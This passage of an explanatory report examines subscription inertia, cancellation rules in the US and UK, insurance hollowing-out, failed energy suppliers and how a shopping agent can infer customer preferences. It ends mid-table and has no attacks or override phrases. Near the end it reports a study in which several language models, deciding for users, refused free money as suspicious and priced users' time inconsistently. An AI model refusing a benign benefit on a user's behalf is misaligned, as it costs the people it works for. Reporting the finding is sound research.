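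To work out what the delays are worth, Einav and colleagues modeled subscribers as attentive in some months and not in others. An attentive subscriber cancels if the service is no longer worth its price. The estimated chance of being attentive in a given month averaged 18% across the ten services and ranged from about 4% to 50%. Inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would have earned if customers were always attentive. At the service with the largest effect, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if customers were always attentive.

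A second model, in which people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, fits nearly as well and gives an average increase of 120%. The data aren't enough to distinguish between the two models, but Einav and colleagues suspect, based on other research, that inattention matters more.

The 18% is close to the break-even chance in the £20 example, so a customer who always wanted to leave at the first £45 bill, and who paid attention as often as subscribers to the average service, would roughly break even. If they paid attention only as often as subscribers to the least closely monitored service, they would lose roughly £157. But 18% is not a safe default, because individuals differ as well as services, and a few people who never look at their statements can outweigh many who do. The estimate is also of little use for free trials, because the economists left out each subscription's first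 month, when many more people quit.

Some customers anticipate their own inertia. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically.

### Electricity customers who stay where they are

Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017), in *Power to Choose?*, studied the first four years of the Texas retail electricity market, which opened in 2002. Every household started with the old local utility's retail arm and could move to a cheaper company in any month at no charge. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have saved the average household around $100 in the first year, or 8% of its electricity spending. After more than four years, the old company still had over 60% of the market.

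The economists estimate that its customers looked at other companies in only about 2% of months, roughly once every four or five years. They were most likely to look just after a large bill, usually in summer, and showed no sign of looking in anticipation of one. Loyalty to the familiar name also discouraged switching. Households valued the name at about $60 a month at first, perhaps because some believed a new company's power would be less reliable, but by the fifth year this had dropped below $15.

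A 2% chance of leaving would make the introductory offer in the example £231 more expensive. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for most people who use a shopping agent, because the Texas figure describes households that had never chosen a company. Someone who has just taken an introductory offer has shown at least some interest in prices.

The Texas study is about inertia in general. *Competing for (In)attention* (Kahn-Lang, 2022) shows how sellers can use that inertia, based on bills from Baltimore, where 79 suppliers served households over a little more than three years. The median contract fixed the price for two months, then usually renewed month by month at a price the supplier could change. A quarter of households paid over 35% more than the median price, and the top 5% paid at least double, or about $75 a month extra.

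In an interview with the research institute Resources for the Future, Kahn-Lang reported that prices rise on average with each renewal. Some households signed up at a price of zero and then saw it climb. Most households had little idea what they were paying. When a survey asked people to guess their price per kilowatt-hour, 82% guessed more than 50 cents, although nobody was charged that much and the median price was about 9 cents.

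This case is harder for an agent than the £20 offer, where the contract fixes the later price. With a two-month rate, the agent has to guess the price for the other ten months of the first year. The safest guess is probably the price the supplier's long-standing customers pay, if the agent can find it, and otherwise a range that extends well above the market average. Baltimore households can fall back on the regulated default rate, which was 7 or 8 cents, so an agent could take the cheap months and then return its customer to the default.

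High prices in Baltimore come from direct marketing as well as renewals. Door-to-door sellers and those with tables in shops sign people up at high prices from the first day, and far fewer people joined at those prices while the pandemic kept such sellers at home. In Kahn-Lang's model, banning direct marketing would help customers overall, mainly because more of them would stay on the regulated rate. But it would raise average prices for those left in the market, because salespeople at the door remind customers to check what they pay.

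Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer would pay through the same sales channel. An agent that buys car insurance in Britain is therefore less likely to get a low first-year price followed by a penalty for loyalty. It should still compare prices at each renewal, because an insurer can raise its price for new and existing customers together, and a rival may be cheaper.

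### What a monitoring agent changes

If an agent buys the £20 offer and then stops, the customer's chance of leaving doesn't change, and someone with a 5% chance of leaving each month still has an expected loss of £145. An agent that keeps checking prices can move the customer to the £28 offer on the day of the rise and save the £96. If it finds another £20 offer every year, the saving over three years is £288.

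The monitoring has to cost less than it saves. A saving of £96 over 36 months is £2.67 a month, so a service that charges £3 a month costs more than it saves. With a new introductory offer each year, the limit is £8 a month. Companies that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions often charge by subscription themselves, as Einav and colleagues note, and a customer can also forget to cancel that subscription.

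The agent also has to be reliable. If a customer has a 5% chance of leaving each month after the agent fails to switch on time, the introductory offer is worth taking only when the agent is at least 60% likely to succeed. For a customer who would never leave unaided, the agent must be at least 76% likely to succeed.

Reaching 60% is harder than it sounds because the agent must still have authority to act, it must remember the date, another seller must accept the customer, and the cancellation must go through. If each of these four conditions is 90% likely and they are independent, the switch happens 66% of the time, and the expected saving falls from £96 to about £13.

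The agent's authority to switch has to last as long as the contract does. A customer may delete the app, change a password or let a payment permission expire in the eleven months before the agent is needed. Asking for approval at the time of the switch is safer for the customer, but the switch then depends on the customer replying. If the agent asks every month and gets an answer half the time, q rises to 50%, and the offer saves £62. Switchcraft avoids this problem by sending opt-out emails and switching customers who don't reply, instead of letting their contracts renew.

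The agent should time its cancellation reminder to meet the notice period, because each month of delay costs £17. The New England gyms charged for the following month if a member cancelled after the 10th, so a delay of one day could cost $85. Texans tended to start looking for alternatives after a big bill arrived. An agent can do better by comparing every bill with the price it expected, which would also catch unannounced monthly changes in a market like Baltimore's.

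**Eligibility as a new customer.** Sellers often reserve introductory prices for people who haven't been customers recently. If each seller makes former customers wait two years, an agent needs three sellers with similar offers to keep a customer continuously on 12-month introductory prices. That was possible in Baltimore, where Kahn-Lang thinks a savvy customer could have switched between offers and perhaps always paid a price of zero for electricity supply. It may not be possible for home broadband at an address with two providers. The customer there can still switch to the £28 offer, but the agent should expect to save £96, not £288.

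Some sellers check a customer's credit before accepting them, and frequent applications can lower a credit score. Daniel Raimi, who interviewed Kahn-Lang for Resources for the Future, used to move between credit card offers until he realized how much this hurt his score. How much a lower score matters depends on what the customer plans to borrow. If it adds a quarter of a percentage point to the rate on a $300,000 mortgage, the customer pays about $750 more in the first year, many times the $50 at stake in the credit card experiment. An agent should ask about any upcoming loan before it starts switching cards. It should also count the fee for moving a debt, since a 3% charge on $2,500 would be $75.

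Before buying, the agent should find the seller's cancellation page or address and check that it could complete each step. The gyms accepted cancellations in person or in writing, and an agent in a web browser can't cancel in person. Electricity is easier because in most American states with a choice of supplier, a customer can switch without dealing with the old one. Some sellers may try to stop agents from cancelling, and an agent that has never cancelled with a particular seller should assume a success rate well below 90%. Stopping payment is a poor substitute for cancelling, because the customer may still owe the money.

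An agent that won't be around later can cancel the renewal on the day it buys, if the contract allows, so that the customer keeps the low price until the period ends and then the service stops. This suits a newspaper or film subscription, but not car insurance, because a customer who forgets to buy a new policy may end up driving without cover. Cancelling on the first day also doesn't work for the £20 offer if the seller treats the £45 months as part of the same open-ended contract and acts on a cancellation immediately. In that case, the agent should normally choose the £28 offer, unless the customer's record shows that they cancel promptly when an introductory price ends.

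### Rules on cancelling in the United States

American law allows a seller to treat a customer's silence as permission to keep charging, an arrangement called a negative option. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 federal law, requires sellers who do this online to disclose the important terms before they take billing details, get the customer's express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

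In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to go further, announcing a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up for every kind of negative option. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The decision brought back the original 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that this rule covers only prenotification plans. Under these plans, a seller announces that it will send goods unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do.

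The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with a request for comments, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). It also continues to enforce ROSCA. Rijo reports that in January 2026 the FTC accused the question-and-answer site JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging monthly fees of up to $125.

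Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. If an agent signed up there through a web page, there is a good argument that it should be able to cancel through one.

The card networks' rules may be more useful to an agent than the federal ones, because they specify when the seller must notify the customer. For free trials and introductory offers, Visa requires the seller to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge. Mastercard's window is three to seven days before the charge. The message goes to the cardholder, so an agent without access to the customer's email will miss it.

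### Rules on cancelling in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is about to adopt a much broader system. *‘Subscription traps’ and the DMCC Act*, by Withey and Safavi (2026) of the law firm Browne Jacobson, estimates that the country has 155 million active subscriptions, on which people spend about £26 billion a year. Around £1.6 billion of that, or 6%, pays for subscriptions they don't want.

A ministerial statement from April, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), lists the new duties in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Businesses must give clear information before the sale, send regular reminders, make cancelling straightforward and let customers who signed up online cancel online. Customers also get a 14-day cooling-off period when a free or discounted trial moves to full price, and another when a contract of 12 months or more renews automatically.

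A cooling-off period gives customers a second chance to leave just after the price rises, but they still have to notice the rise. In the £20 example, customers who otherwise have a 5% chance of leaving each month would break even on the offer only if a reminder at the time of the rise persuaded 60% of them to leave at once. Einav and colleagues' model suggests that if services had to ask customers for an active decision every six months, the extra revenue from inattention would fall by 45%.

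The new system will also help agents that cancel early. Slaughter and May's *Spotlight on subscription contracts* says that sellers will not be able to limit cancellation of a renewal to a narrow window, such as the 30 or 60 days before it happens. An agent could therefore turn off the renewal of an annual subscription soon after buying it, instead of returning eleven months later.

None of this is in force yet. The government had planned to start in spring 2027, but on 10 August the Prime Minister brought the date forward to January, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. The draft of *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* sets a start date of 1 January 2027 and still needs Parliament's approval. It applies only to contracts that begin once the new system is in force. An agent about to start an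 annual subscription in December might save its customer some trouble by waiting a few weeks, if the price will stay the same.

Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* quotes draft government guidance that excludes utilities, insurance, financial services and telecoms from the new rules, and Travers Smith's *The UK's new subscription contracts regime* gives a similar list. Under these rules, a newspaper that moves a reader from a trial to the full price will have to offer the cooling-off period, but a broadband company that raises its price from £22 to £38 after six months will not, and neither will an energy supplier. For the excluded contracts, a shopping agent has to look up the separate rules for each industry, such as the 49-day rule on energy exit fees.

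## Allowing for service quality, thin cover and rare losses

A car insurance policy usually promises to pay the market value of a stolen car, but it doesn't state how long the customer will have to argue to get it. Which?'s *Regulation of the Consumer Insurance Market* (2026), a submission to a House of Lords inquiry, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found some insurers making low first offers and expecting to raise them only for customers who objected. The FCA secured £200 million, about £740 each, for 270,000 people whose insurers had underpaid them for stolen or written-off cars. An agent that had read every clause of two such policies could have rated them as equal, even if only one of the insurers made low first offers.

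Contracts also don't show how long a complaint will take to resolve or whether the supplier will still be in business next winter. An agent has to estimate both from how the supplier has treated other customers, and the records are often poor.

### Whether price comparison strips out insurance cover

Comparison sites generally list the cheapest insurance policies first, so an insurer can climb the list by removing cover that the list doesn't show. The British industry calls this hollowing out. James Daley of Fairer Finance, a consumer research group, told a committee of the UK Parliament in June 2026 that a brand has to be in the top five on a comparison site to sell there. Daley thinks this has led to less cover and higher excesses (deductibles).

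The most thorough official test of this claim is the CMA's *Digital comparison tools market study* (2017). Conditions were right for hollowing out. On two sites that supplied data, 65% and 76% of home insurance buyers chose one of the first five suppliers listed, and 41% of recent users of comparison sites had neither sorted nor filtered their results. But the CMA found little sign of harm. It asked seven insurers how often claims ended with no payment, and the proportion was about the same for policies bought through comparison sites as for those bought direct. Defaqto, a company that rates insurance policies, said quality had been improving. Several insurers complained that the focus on price had hurt quality, but provided no evidence.

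That test has a serious weakness because it compares two ways of buying at one moment. The CMA notes elsewhere in the study that many suppliers offer the same deals on their own websites as on comparison sites. If an insurer reduces a policy's cover to compete on price and sells the reduced version everywhere, unpaid claims will rise equally in both groups and the comparison will not detect the change. A better test would follow the same policies over several years.

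Fairer Finance (2017) disputed the CMA's conclusion on the day it appeared, and Fairer Finance (2018) then reported on a small study that tracked travel, car and home policies for 15 months. It found a "small but significant" number of cuts in cover and, more often, increases in excesses or fees. Underwriters said that a separate excess for water leaks had been rare 20 years earlier, but one of £250 was now common. Which? cites Defaqto figures that show a larger, later change. The share of travel policies covering airline failure fell from 51% in 2019 to 12% in 2024, although travellers had come to want this cover more. Neither finding proves that comparison sites were responsible. Insurers may have dropped airline-failure cover partly because airlines looked riskier after the pandemic.

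Some apparent hollowing out is only unbundling. Home insurance used to include accidental damage to televisions as standard. Many insurers now sell that cover separately, which suits people who don't want it. An agent can allow for unbundling by comparing every insurer's price for the same set of cover.

The CMA did find a problem with excesses. Customers chose higher voluntary excesses on comparison sites than when buying direct, possibly because of how the forms were set up. The CMA's supporting paper *Digital comparison tools* describes one site that set the excess to £250 by default and another that had no default. An agent that leaves such a default unchanged makes a decision about the customer's risk without evaluating it. If raising the excess from £100 to £250 takes £9 off the premium, the higher excess saves money on average only for a customer whose chance of claiming is below 6%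 a year.

The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* is the best source on what happens to claims. The last row of the table comes from *Written Evidence (CIM0037)* by the Digital Comparison Association, the trade body for three large comparison sites.

| | Home | Travel | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims accepted | 62–71% | 83–86% | 99% |
| Share of premiums paid out in claims | 48% | 44–48% | 59% |
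| Share of purchases made through comparison sites | 27% | 26% | 34% |

If comparison sites were the main cause of rejected claims, motor insurance should have the highest rejection rate, but it has the lowest. The association overstates this contrast, because its main text compares the sites' 55–60% share of *new* motor premiums with their share of *all* home and travel purchases. On the same measure, the gap is only about six to eight percentage points. Motor claims may also be rejected less often because a car crash is easier to prove than the cause of a leaking roof.

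The FCA warns that the home insurance data isn't meant for choosing a policy and that insurers count claims inconsistently. Which? names Lloyds Banking Group among three firms that accepted fewer than half of buildings claims in 2024. Lloyds replied in Insurance Times that its data includes enquiries that other firms leave out, and that it had accepted 83% of claims. Customer surveys also seem to disagree. FIN's *FCA takes notice of insurance super complaint* (2025) reports that 79% of claimants were satisfied with how their insurer handled the claim, while a Which? survey of over 3,000 claimants found that 48% had at least one problem. A claimant who had to chase the insurer twice but got paid could be in both groups.

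The low settlement rate for storm damage is harder to explain away. Only 32% of people who claimed in 2024 received a settlement. Which? reviewed 133 buildings policies and found that one in five defined a storm in a way that contradicted industry guidance and most customers' understanding of the word.

By 2026 even the comparison sites accepted that "hollowed out" products existed. The Digital Comparison Association blames the 2022 ban on charging loyal customers more, which it says led insurers to sell many tiers of nearly identical policies. The association has an obvious interest in blaming something other than price ranking, but Fairer Finance, which has no such interest, also thinks the ban accelerated hollowing out. It adds that many car policies no longer cover windscreens. The evidence that insurers have reduced particular kinds of cover is fairly good, but the evidence about why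 is weak. Whatever the reason, an agent needs to check whether a policy covers windscreens.

### The British energy suppliers that failed

Between July 2021 and mid-2022, 29 British energy suppliers serving about 4 million households failed. Many had grown quickly by offering some of the lowest tariffs on comparison sites, and some could do so because they hadn't bought their customers' energy in advance. When wholesale gas prices rose several-fold during 2021, those suppliers had to buy at the new prices and sell at the old ones. They couldn't recover the difference from customers on default tariffs either, because the price cap changed only twice a year. Most had little capital to absorb the losses, and Ofgem, the regulator, had for years set low requirements for entering the market.

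Customers kept their supply without interruption. Ofgem appointed a new supplier for most of them and protected any credit on their accounts, but they lost their cheap tariff. Suppose a household had fixed its energy at £1,000 a year and its supplier failed at the start of October 2021 with twelve months to go. The capped price for typical use was £1,277 a year until the end of March and £1,971 a year for the next six months. If it used the same amount of energy each month, the household would have paid about £1,620 for the year, or £620 more than it had agreed.

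If a financially stronger company had offered the same fixed tariff for £1,060, the cheaper company was worth choosing only if its chance of failing was below about 10%. Roughly half the suppliers in the market failed. The high wholesale prices that bankrupted them also made replacement tariffs expensive. An agent could easily have missed this danger by assuming that it could replace a failed supplier at current prices, and so counting the loss as zero.

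Other households paid as well, because suppliers recovered the cost of moving customers to new suppliers through bills across the country. In 2022 the National Audit Office put that cost at £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household. This figure excluded Bulb, which had around 1.5 million customers and was too large for the usual process. The government financed Bulb until Octopus took it over in December 2022, and Octopus later repaid the public money that had supported the takeover.

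A household that had picked a careful supplier still paid the £94. An agent working for one customer has no reason to include that cost, since the customer will owe it whichever supplier they choose. If millions of people used such agents, each agent could give sound advice and together they could still send a lot of business to fragile companies. Only a regulator can really fix that, and Ofgem has since introduced minimum capital requirements. These don't rule out failure. Rebel Energy collapsed in April 2025 with about 80,000 household customers.

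An agent can look for some warning signs itself, such as late accounts, very fast growth, or a fixed price below the cost of buying the energy in advance. The last is probably the most useful, because it means the supplier is either losing money on purpose or betting that prices will fall.

### Griddy and the Texas storm

Griddy was a Texas electricity company that charged households the wholesale price, which could change every few minutes, plus delivery costs and a membership fee of $9.99 a month. The wholesale price was usually a few cents per kWh, so customers did well in most months.

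In February 2021 a severe winter storm shut down much of the state's power generation. The regulator ordered wholesale prices to the legal maximum of $9 per kWh, and they stayed there for about four days. A Griddy household with electric heating that used 100 kWh a day and still had power would have run up a $3,600 bill over the four days. If Griddy normally saved it $25 a month compared with a fixed rate, that bill equaled twelve years of savings.

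Griddy had urged its roughly 29,000 customers to leave before the worst of the storm, but some found that other companies wouldn't take them until it had passed. An agent that watched prices every hour would have had the same problem. Griddy went bankrupt in March. A settlement with the state released about 24,000 customers from some $29 million in unpaid bills, an average of around $1,200 each. Customers who had already paid were in a weaker position. Texas banned this kind of contract for households later that year.

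Even a correct calculation of average cost might have favoured Griddy. If a storm like this comes once in 20 years, its expected cost is $3,600 / 20 = $180 a year. The household saves $300 a year in ordinary months, so it comes out $120 a year ahead on average. But when the storm comes, the household gets a bill for $3,600 in one week, and many households can't pay that.

Checking a plan against the previous year's prices works well for Texas plans with usage credits, but it would have failed here because 2020 had nothing comparable. The $9 maximum was public, though, so an agent could have multiplied it by a few days of winter usage before signing anyone up.

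### Estimating quality from complaints, claims and outages

A supplier with 50 customers and no complaints looks perfect. If the average complaint rate in the market is 5%, though, an entirely average supplier would still have about an 8% chance of getting no complaints from 50 customers. The usual remedy is to pull small samples towards the market average:

estimated rate = (complaints + k × market rate) / (customers + k).

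Here k is the weight the agent gives to the average, measured in customers. With k at 200, the supplier's estimate is (0 + 10) / 250 = 4%. A second supplier with 150 complaints from 5,000 customers has a raw rate of 3% and an estimate of about 3.1%, so it ranks above the first, which has no complaints.

The right k depends on how much suppliers really differ. If m is the market rate and v is the variance of suppliers' true rates, a common choice is

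k = m × (1 − m) / v − 1.

A weight of 200 is about right when true rates are typically within about 1.5 percentage points of the 5% average. If they typically vary by three points, the weight k falls to about 52 and the small supplier's estimate to 2.5%, because a good record is then more likely to reflect a good company. The average should also come from similar firms. If suppliers less than two years old average 9%, the estimate for a new one with no complaints from 50 customers should be 7.2%, using a weight of 200.

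The next step is to turn the estimates into money. If a complaint costs the customer £80 in time and trouble, the difference between complaint rates of 4% and 3.1% is worth less than £1 a year, so rates this low should rarely outweigh a real difference in price.

Claims matter far more. For a home insurance customer with a 5% chance of claiming each year and an average claim of £4,000, moving from an insurer that accepts 65% of claims to one that accepts 80% is worth 0.05 × £4,000 × 0.15 = £30 a year. But the two versions of Lloyds' acceptance rate differ by more than 33 points, which would be worth over £66 a year. Until insurers count claims the same way, an agent should give published acceptance rates for home insurance little weight and avoid choosing between two insurers based on those rates alone. It should be especially cautious about young insurers' rates. One such insurer told Insurance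 Times that its low rate came from a very small book of business with many claims still open rather than rejected.

The share of premiums that insurers pay out is more useful for judging a type of product than a particular company. In 2022 the share was only 7% for GAP insurance, which covers the gap between what a car cost and what an insurer pays if the car is written off. The FCA later got firms to stop selling GAP insurance until they could show that it was fair value. An agent that finds a share that low should check whether the customer needs the product at all.

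For broadband, the equivalent record is outages. The CMA's *Making comparison easier and more effective* (2017) found that comparison sites didn't take reliability into account, even though the telecoms regulator had published some data on it. An agent that can get the outage figures can easily work out how much extra a more reliable provider is worth. If a customer loses £15 for every working hour offline, a provider that is down for four working hours a year instead of ten is worth up to £90 a year more.

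### Minimum standards and losses a household can't absorb

Some harms are hard to price. A traveller whose insurer refuses to pay for heart surgery abroad has lost more than the hospital bill, and a person who depends on a ventilator shouldn't accept a less reliable electricity supply to save £4 a month. In these cases an agent can set a minimum standard, reject offers below it, and rank the rest by total cost. A heart patient's minimum might be a travel policy that covers the existing condition and has a high limit for medical treatment.

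Each minimum standard excludes some cheap offers, so an agent should apply only a few, chosen to fit the customer. Someone driving to France doesn't need cover for airline failure. The Digital Comparison Association argues that people who buy less cover are often making a deliberate choice they can afford, and a blanket rule would take that choice away. It also says that minimum standards for whole products are a matter for the FCA. David Geale of the FCA has warned that standardising terms too far could itself hollow out policies (Insurance Times, 2026), presumably because insurers with better cover would cut it back to the standard. A minimum that an agent sets privately for one customer avoids most of that problem, unless the same agent serves a large share of the market.

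The association also raises the right to take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service as a possible minimum standard. Its members compete with unregulated foreign AI tools, and it says that people who buy through such tools will lose this protection. These buyers should still be able to complain about a British insurer, but they may not be able to complain about the agent's own advice.

Where a loss is only financial, a surcharge can allow for what the household is able to pay:

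risk charge = w × chance of the loss × (loss − amount the household can absorb).

The charge is zero if the household can absorb the whole loss. With w at 1, every dollar the household can't absorb counts twice, once in the expected cost and once in this charge. A household with $1,000 to spare would add 5% × $2,600 = $130 a year to the cost of the Griddy plan, which is more than the plan's $120 average advantage. A household with $2,000 to spare would add $80 and still come out slightly ahead.

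The same charge changes the choice between the two American car policies in the opening section. The cheaper one saved $120 a year but cost $1,500 more after a large claim, so it breaks even at an 8% chance of such a claim a year. For a household that can raise only $500 in an emergency, the break-even chance drops to 4%.

Both w and the chance of the loss are guesses. If storms like the one in 2021 come every ten years instead of every 20, the Griddy plan loses the customer money even on average. Nobody knows the true figure, and an agent shouldn't base its recommendation on a guess. It is safer to work out the worst bill that the contract and the law allow over a few bad days, and reject the offer if the household couldn't pay it. Only the customer can say how much they would pay for service better than these minimums.

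### Ratings that sellers can influence

Star ratings would save an agent much of this work if they were reliable. Sellers can't fake the policy features that Defaqto rates, but they can design policies to score well. One insurer told the CMA that companies build their cover to reach a particular score and may cut whatever the score leaves out or doesn't require. Another thought the ratings were fair on cover but ignored service. If agents all filter for five stars, insurers will have a stronger reason to design cover around the ratings. The ratings had a limited effect on human shoppers. When a site displayed them, policies with two stars got fewer clicks and those with three got more.

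Customer reviews are easier to corrupt. Few of the comparison sites the CMA examined in 2017 mentioned any steps to verify reviews or discourage fake ones. A company with 50 real reviews averaging 3.8 stars can raise its average to 4.25 by buying 30 five-star reviews. Pulling the score towards the market average doesn't solve this, because fake reviews also make the sample look larger. If the market average is 4.0 and is given the weight of 50 reviews, the purchase still raises the company's adjusted score from 3.9 to 4.15.

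Complaint figures from a regulator or ombudsman are harder for a company to alter than reviews, though the Lloyds case shows that firms have some freedom in what they count. An agent should look for agreement between sources that a company would have to manipulate separately. If a broadband company has glowing reviews but twice the usual rate of complaints, the agent should give more weight to the complaints.

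### Quality that falls after the purchase

Even an accurate record of past service may not predict future service. A broadband company can sign up customers on the strength of its support line and then close half the call centre. Rapid growth can also hide a decline for a while. If an insurer doubles its customers in a few months, most of the new ones haven't yet had a reason to claim, so complaints per customer can fall even if the insurer is treating claimants worse. Complaints per claim, which the FCA publishes, avoid that distortion.

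Older complaint data should count for less than recent data. Suppose a supplier had 60 complaints from 2,000 customers last year and 45 from 500 so far this year. The combined rate is 4.2%. If the agent gives last year's data a quarter of the weight, the rate is 6%, which is a better guide to what a new customer will find.

Being able to leave a contract limits the damage only for some services. A household with an unreliable broadband connection can switch within weeks if its contract has no exit fee, so free exit is worth more with a company that has a short record. But insurance customers usually discover how an insurer handles claims after a loss such as a flooded kitchen, when no other insurer will take on the claim. The agent therefore has to check insurance before the purchase and again before each renewal. The renewal check should compare the new policy document with the old one,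 because the excess for water leaks may have gone up even if the premium stayed the same.

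## Learning what the customer would give up for a lower price

A customer who tells an agent to "find me the cheapest" wants to save money, but hasn't said how much more they would pay to avoid an 18-month contract, an hour on hold or a $2,000 deductible. Two customers can give the same instruction about the same offers and need different answers if one expects to move house in the spring and the other has just bought a flat.

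An agent can learn what the customer would give up for a lower price by asking, by studying the customer's past choices, or by assuming that the customer is like most people. It can also treat the instruction as evidence of an objective it only partly knows.

### Ways to fill in the missing preferences

Only the customer knows some facts, such as a planned move, so the agent has to ask about them. Current agents ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 phone tasks, such as booking a restaurant, for a simulated user with a log of 3,051 past events. Every instruction left out some details, including some the agent could work out from the log and others only the user could supply. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. It asked about only 44% of the details that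 only the user could supply, and the other six agents asked about 11% to 26%.

In one case an agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in, apparently without noticing that dates were a choice. An agent could accept a pre-set insurance deductible in the same way. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual option was unavailable. An exit fee doesn't prevent a purchase, so it probably won't prompt the agent to ask.

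Forcing agents to ask questions helps. When Ning and colleagues added a compulsory question phase before each task, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of unknown details it asked about rose from 26% to 85%. But more than half of its requests were now unnecessary.

Customers also may not have an answer ready. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often form a preference during the conversation, helped by examples and explanations. In its example, a shopper looking for clothes has "no strong preference" on length, sleeves or even budget, and more such questions would achieve little. "Do you mind a £60 exit fee?" is similarly hard to answer. The choice is easier when the agent explains that a customer who leaves after a year would pay £455 with offer A and £348 with offer B.

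An agent can learn from a customer's past behaviour without asking questions, and that behaviour can be a more accurate guide than what the customer says, as the gym members' forecasts showed. With only the 50 most relevant events from the log, one model's score on details it could infer rose from 35% to 63%, and the full log didn't raise it further. But as the same model got more history, the share of unknown details it asked about fell from 34% to 21%. Old choices are also ambiguous. A customer who signed an 18-month contract last time may have been happy with the commitment or may never have noticed it.

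Population defaults need no personal data, and a language model supplies them even if nobody wants it to. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) warns that these models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data. An average can be wrong for everyone. If half of all customers would pay £100 to avoid a lock-in and half would pay nothing, an agent that assumes £50 will turn down a £40 saving for people who don't mind the lock-in and accept a £60 saving for people who hate it. Defaults are safest when the stakes are small or nearly everyone has the same preference.

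Treating the instruction as a clue comes from research on how to give AI systems objectives. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind, and the agent then meets new ones. They argue that the agent should read the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, in the context in which the designer wrote it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, which is that people tend to choose an objective that would work well, by their true standards, in the setting they wrote it for. In a shopping context this becomes

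chance of a preference, given the instruction ∝ chance of it beforehand × chance that someone with that preference would give this instruction in that setting.

Suppose a customer has only ever bought broadband on monthly contracts, and the agent thinks they are equally likely to not care about lock-in or to be willing to pay £80 to avoid it. Both kinds of customer would ask for the cheapest contract, because among monthly contracts the cheapest suits them both, so the request leaves the odds at 50:50. The expected harm from a lock-in is £40, so a locked-in offer that saves £30 isn't worth taking.

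Another customer has looked through a list of long and monthly contracts, with the terms clearly marked, and still asks for the cheapest. If 90% of people who don't care about lock-in would do that, and 20% of those who do care, the chance that this customer cares drops to 18%. The expected harm falls to about £15, which is less than the £30 saving, so the saving becomes worth taking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the remaining uncertainty to make plans that avoid risk. A shopping agent that did the same would be wary of terms the customer probably didn't have in mind. This approach is weak because the agent has to guess what the customer had in mind and how common each preference is. Too much wariness also costs money. An agent that avoided every unfamiliar term would have rejected the Texas electricity plan whose usage credit suited the household with varied usage.

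These methods work best together. The agent can learn habits from the customer's history, use defaults for minor terms, and track what remains uncertain so that it knows which questions it still needs to ask.

### How language models price inconvenience

If nobody tells the model what the customer prefers, it decides using its own valuations. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured these valuations in six models. The researchers told each model that it made all of a user's decisions, then asked it to accept or refuse offers of money for the user in return for an inconvenience. The user might get a partial refund for waiting longer for an appointment or walking to a different address. For each inconvenience, the researchers tried 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and estimated the amount at which the model would accept half the time.

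| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Pain at half the user's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

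The highest price for an hour's wait is about 55 times the lowest. At these prices, three of these models would accept a broadband deal that saved €5 but required the customer to spend an hour on hold, and three would reject it.

The same model could also give inconsistent answers. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Most of the models turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, often explaining that the offer looked suspicious. The most extreme case was refusing €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes. Rewriting the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price for an hour of the user's time from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek's from €1.82 to €4.41. When the request was in Chinese, Llama's price rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000. Asking the models to reason before answering made them less likely to treat free money as suspicious, but it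 lowered the price they put on the user's time. Mixtral's fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

The study has no human prices to compare these with, so it can't show which model is closest to right. But the language a customer writes in doesn't change what an hour of their time is worth.

Those models are now old, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same university, includes the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each language model chose one room from each of 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price, which gives the extra amount the language model would pay for that feature. The feature most like the absence of an exit fee is a refundable booking. An earlier survey at a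 Hong Kong hotel provides human figures.

| Extra paid per night for a refundable booking | No information about the user | Student on a tight budget | Business traveller whose company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel guests (general, leisure, business) | HK$122 | HK$115 | HK$144 |
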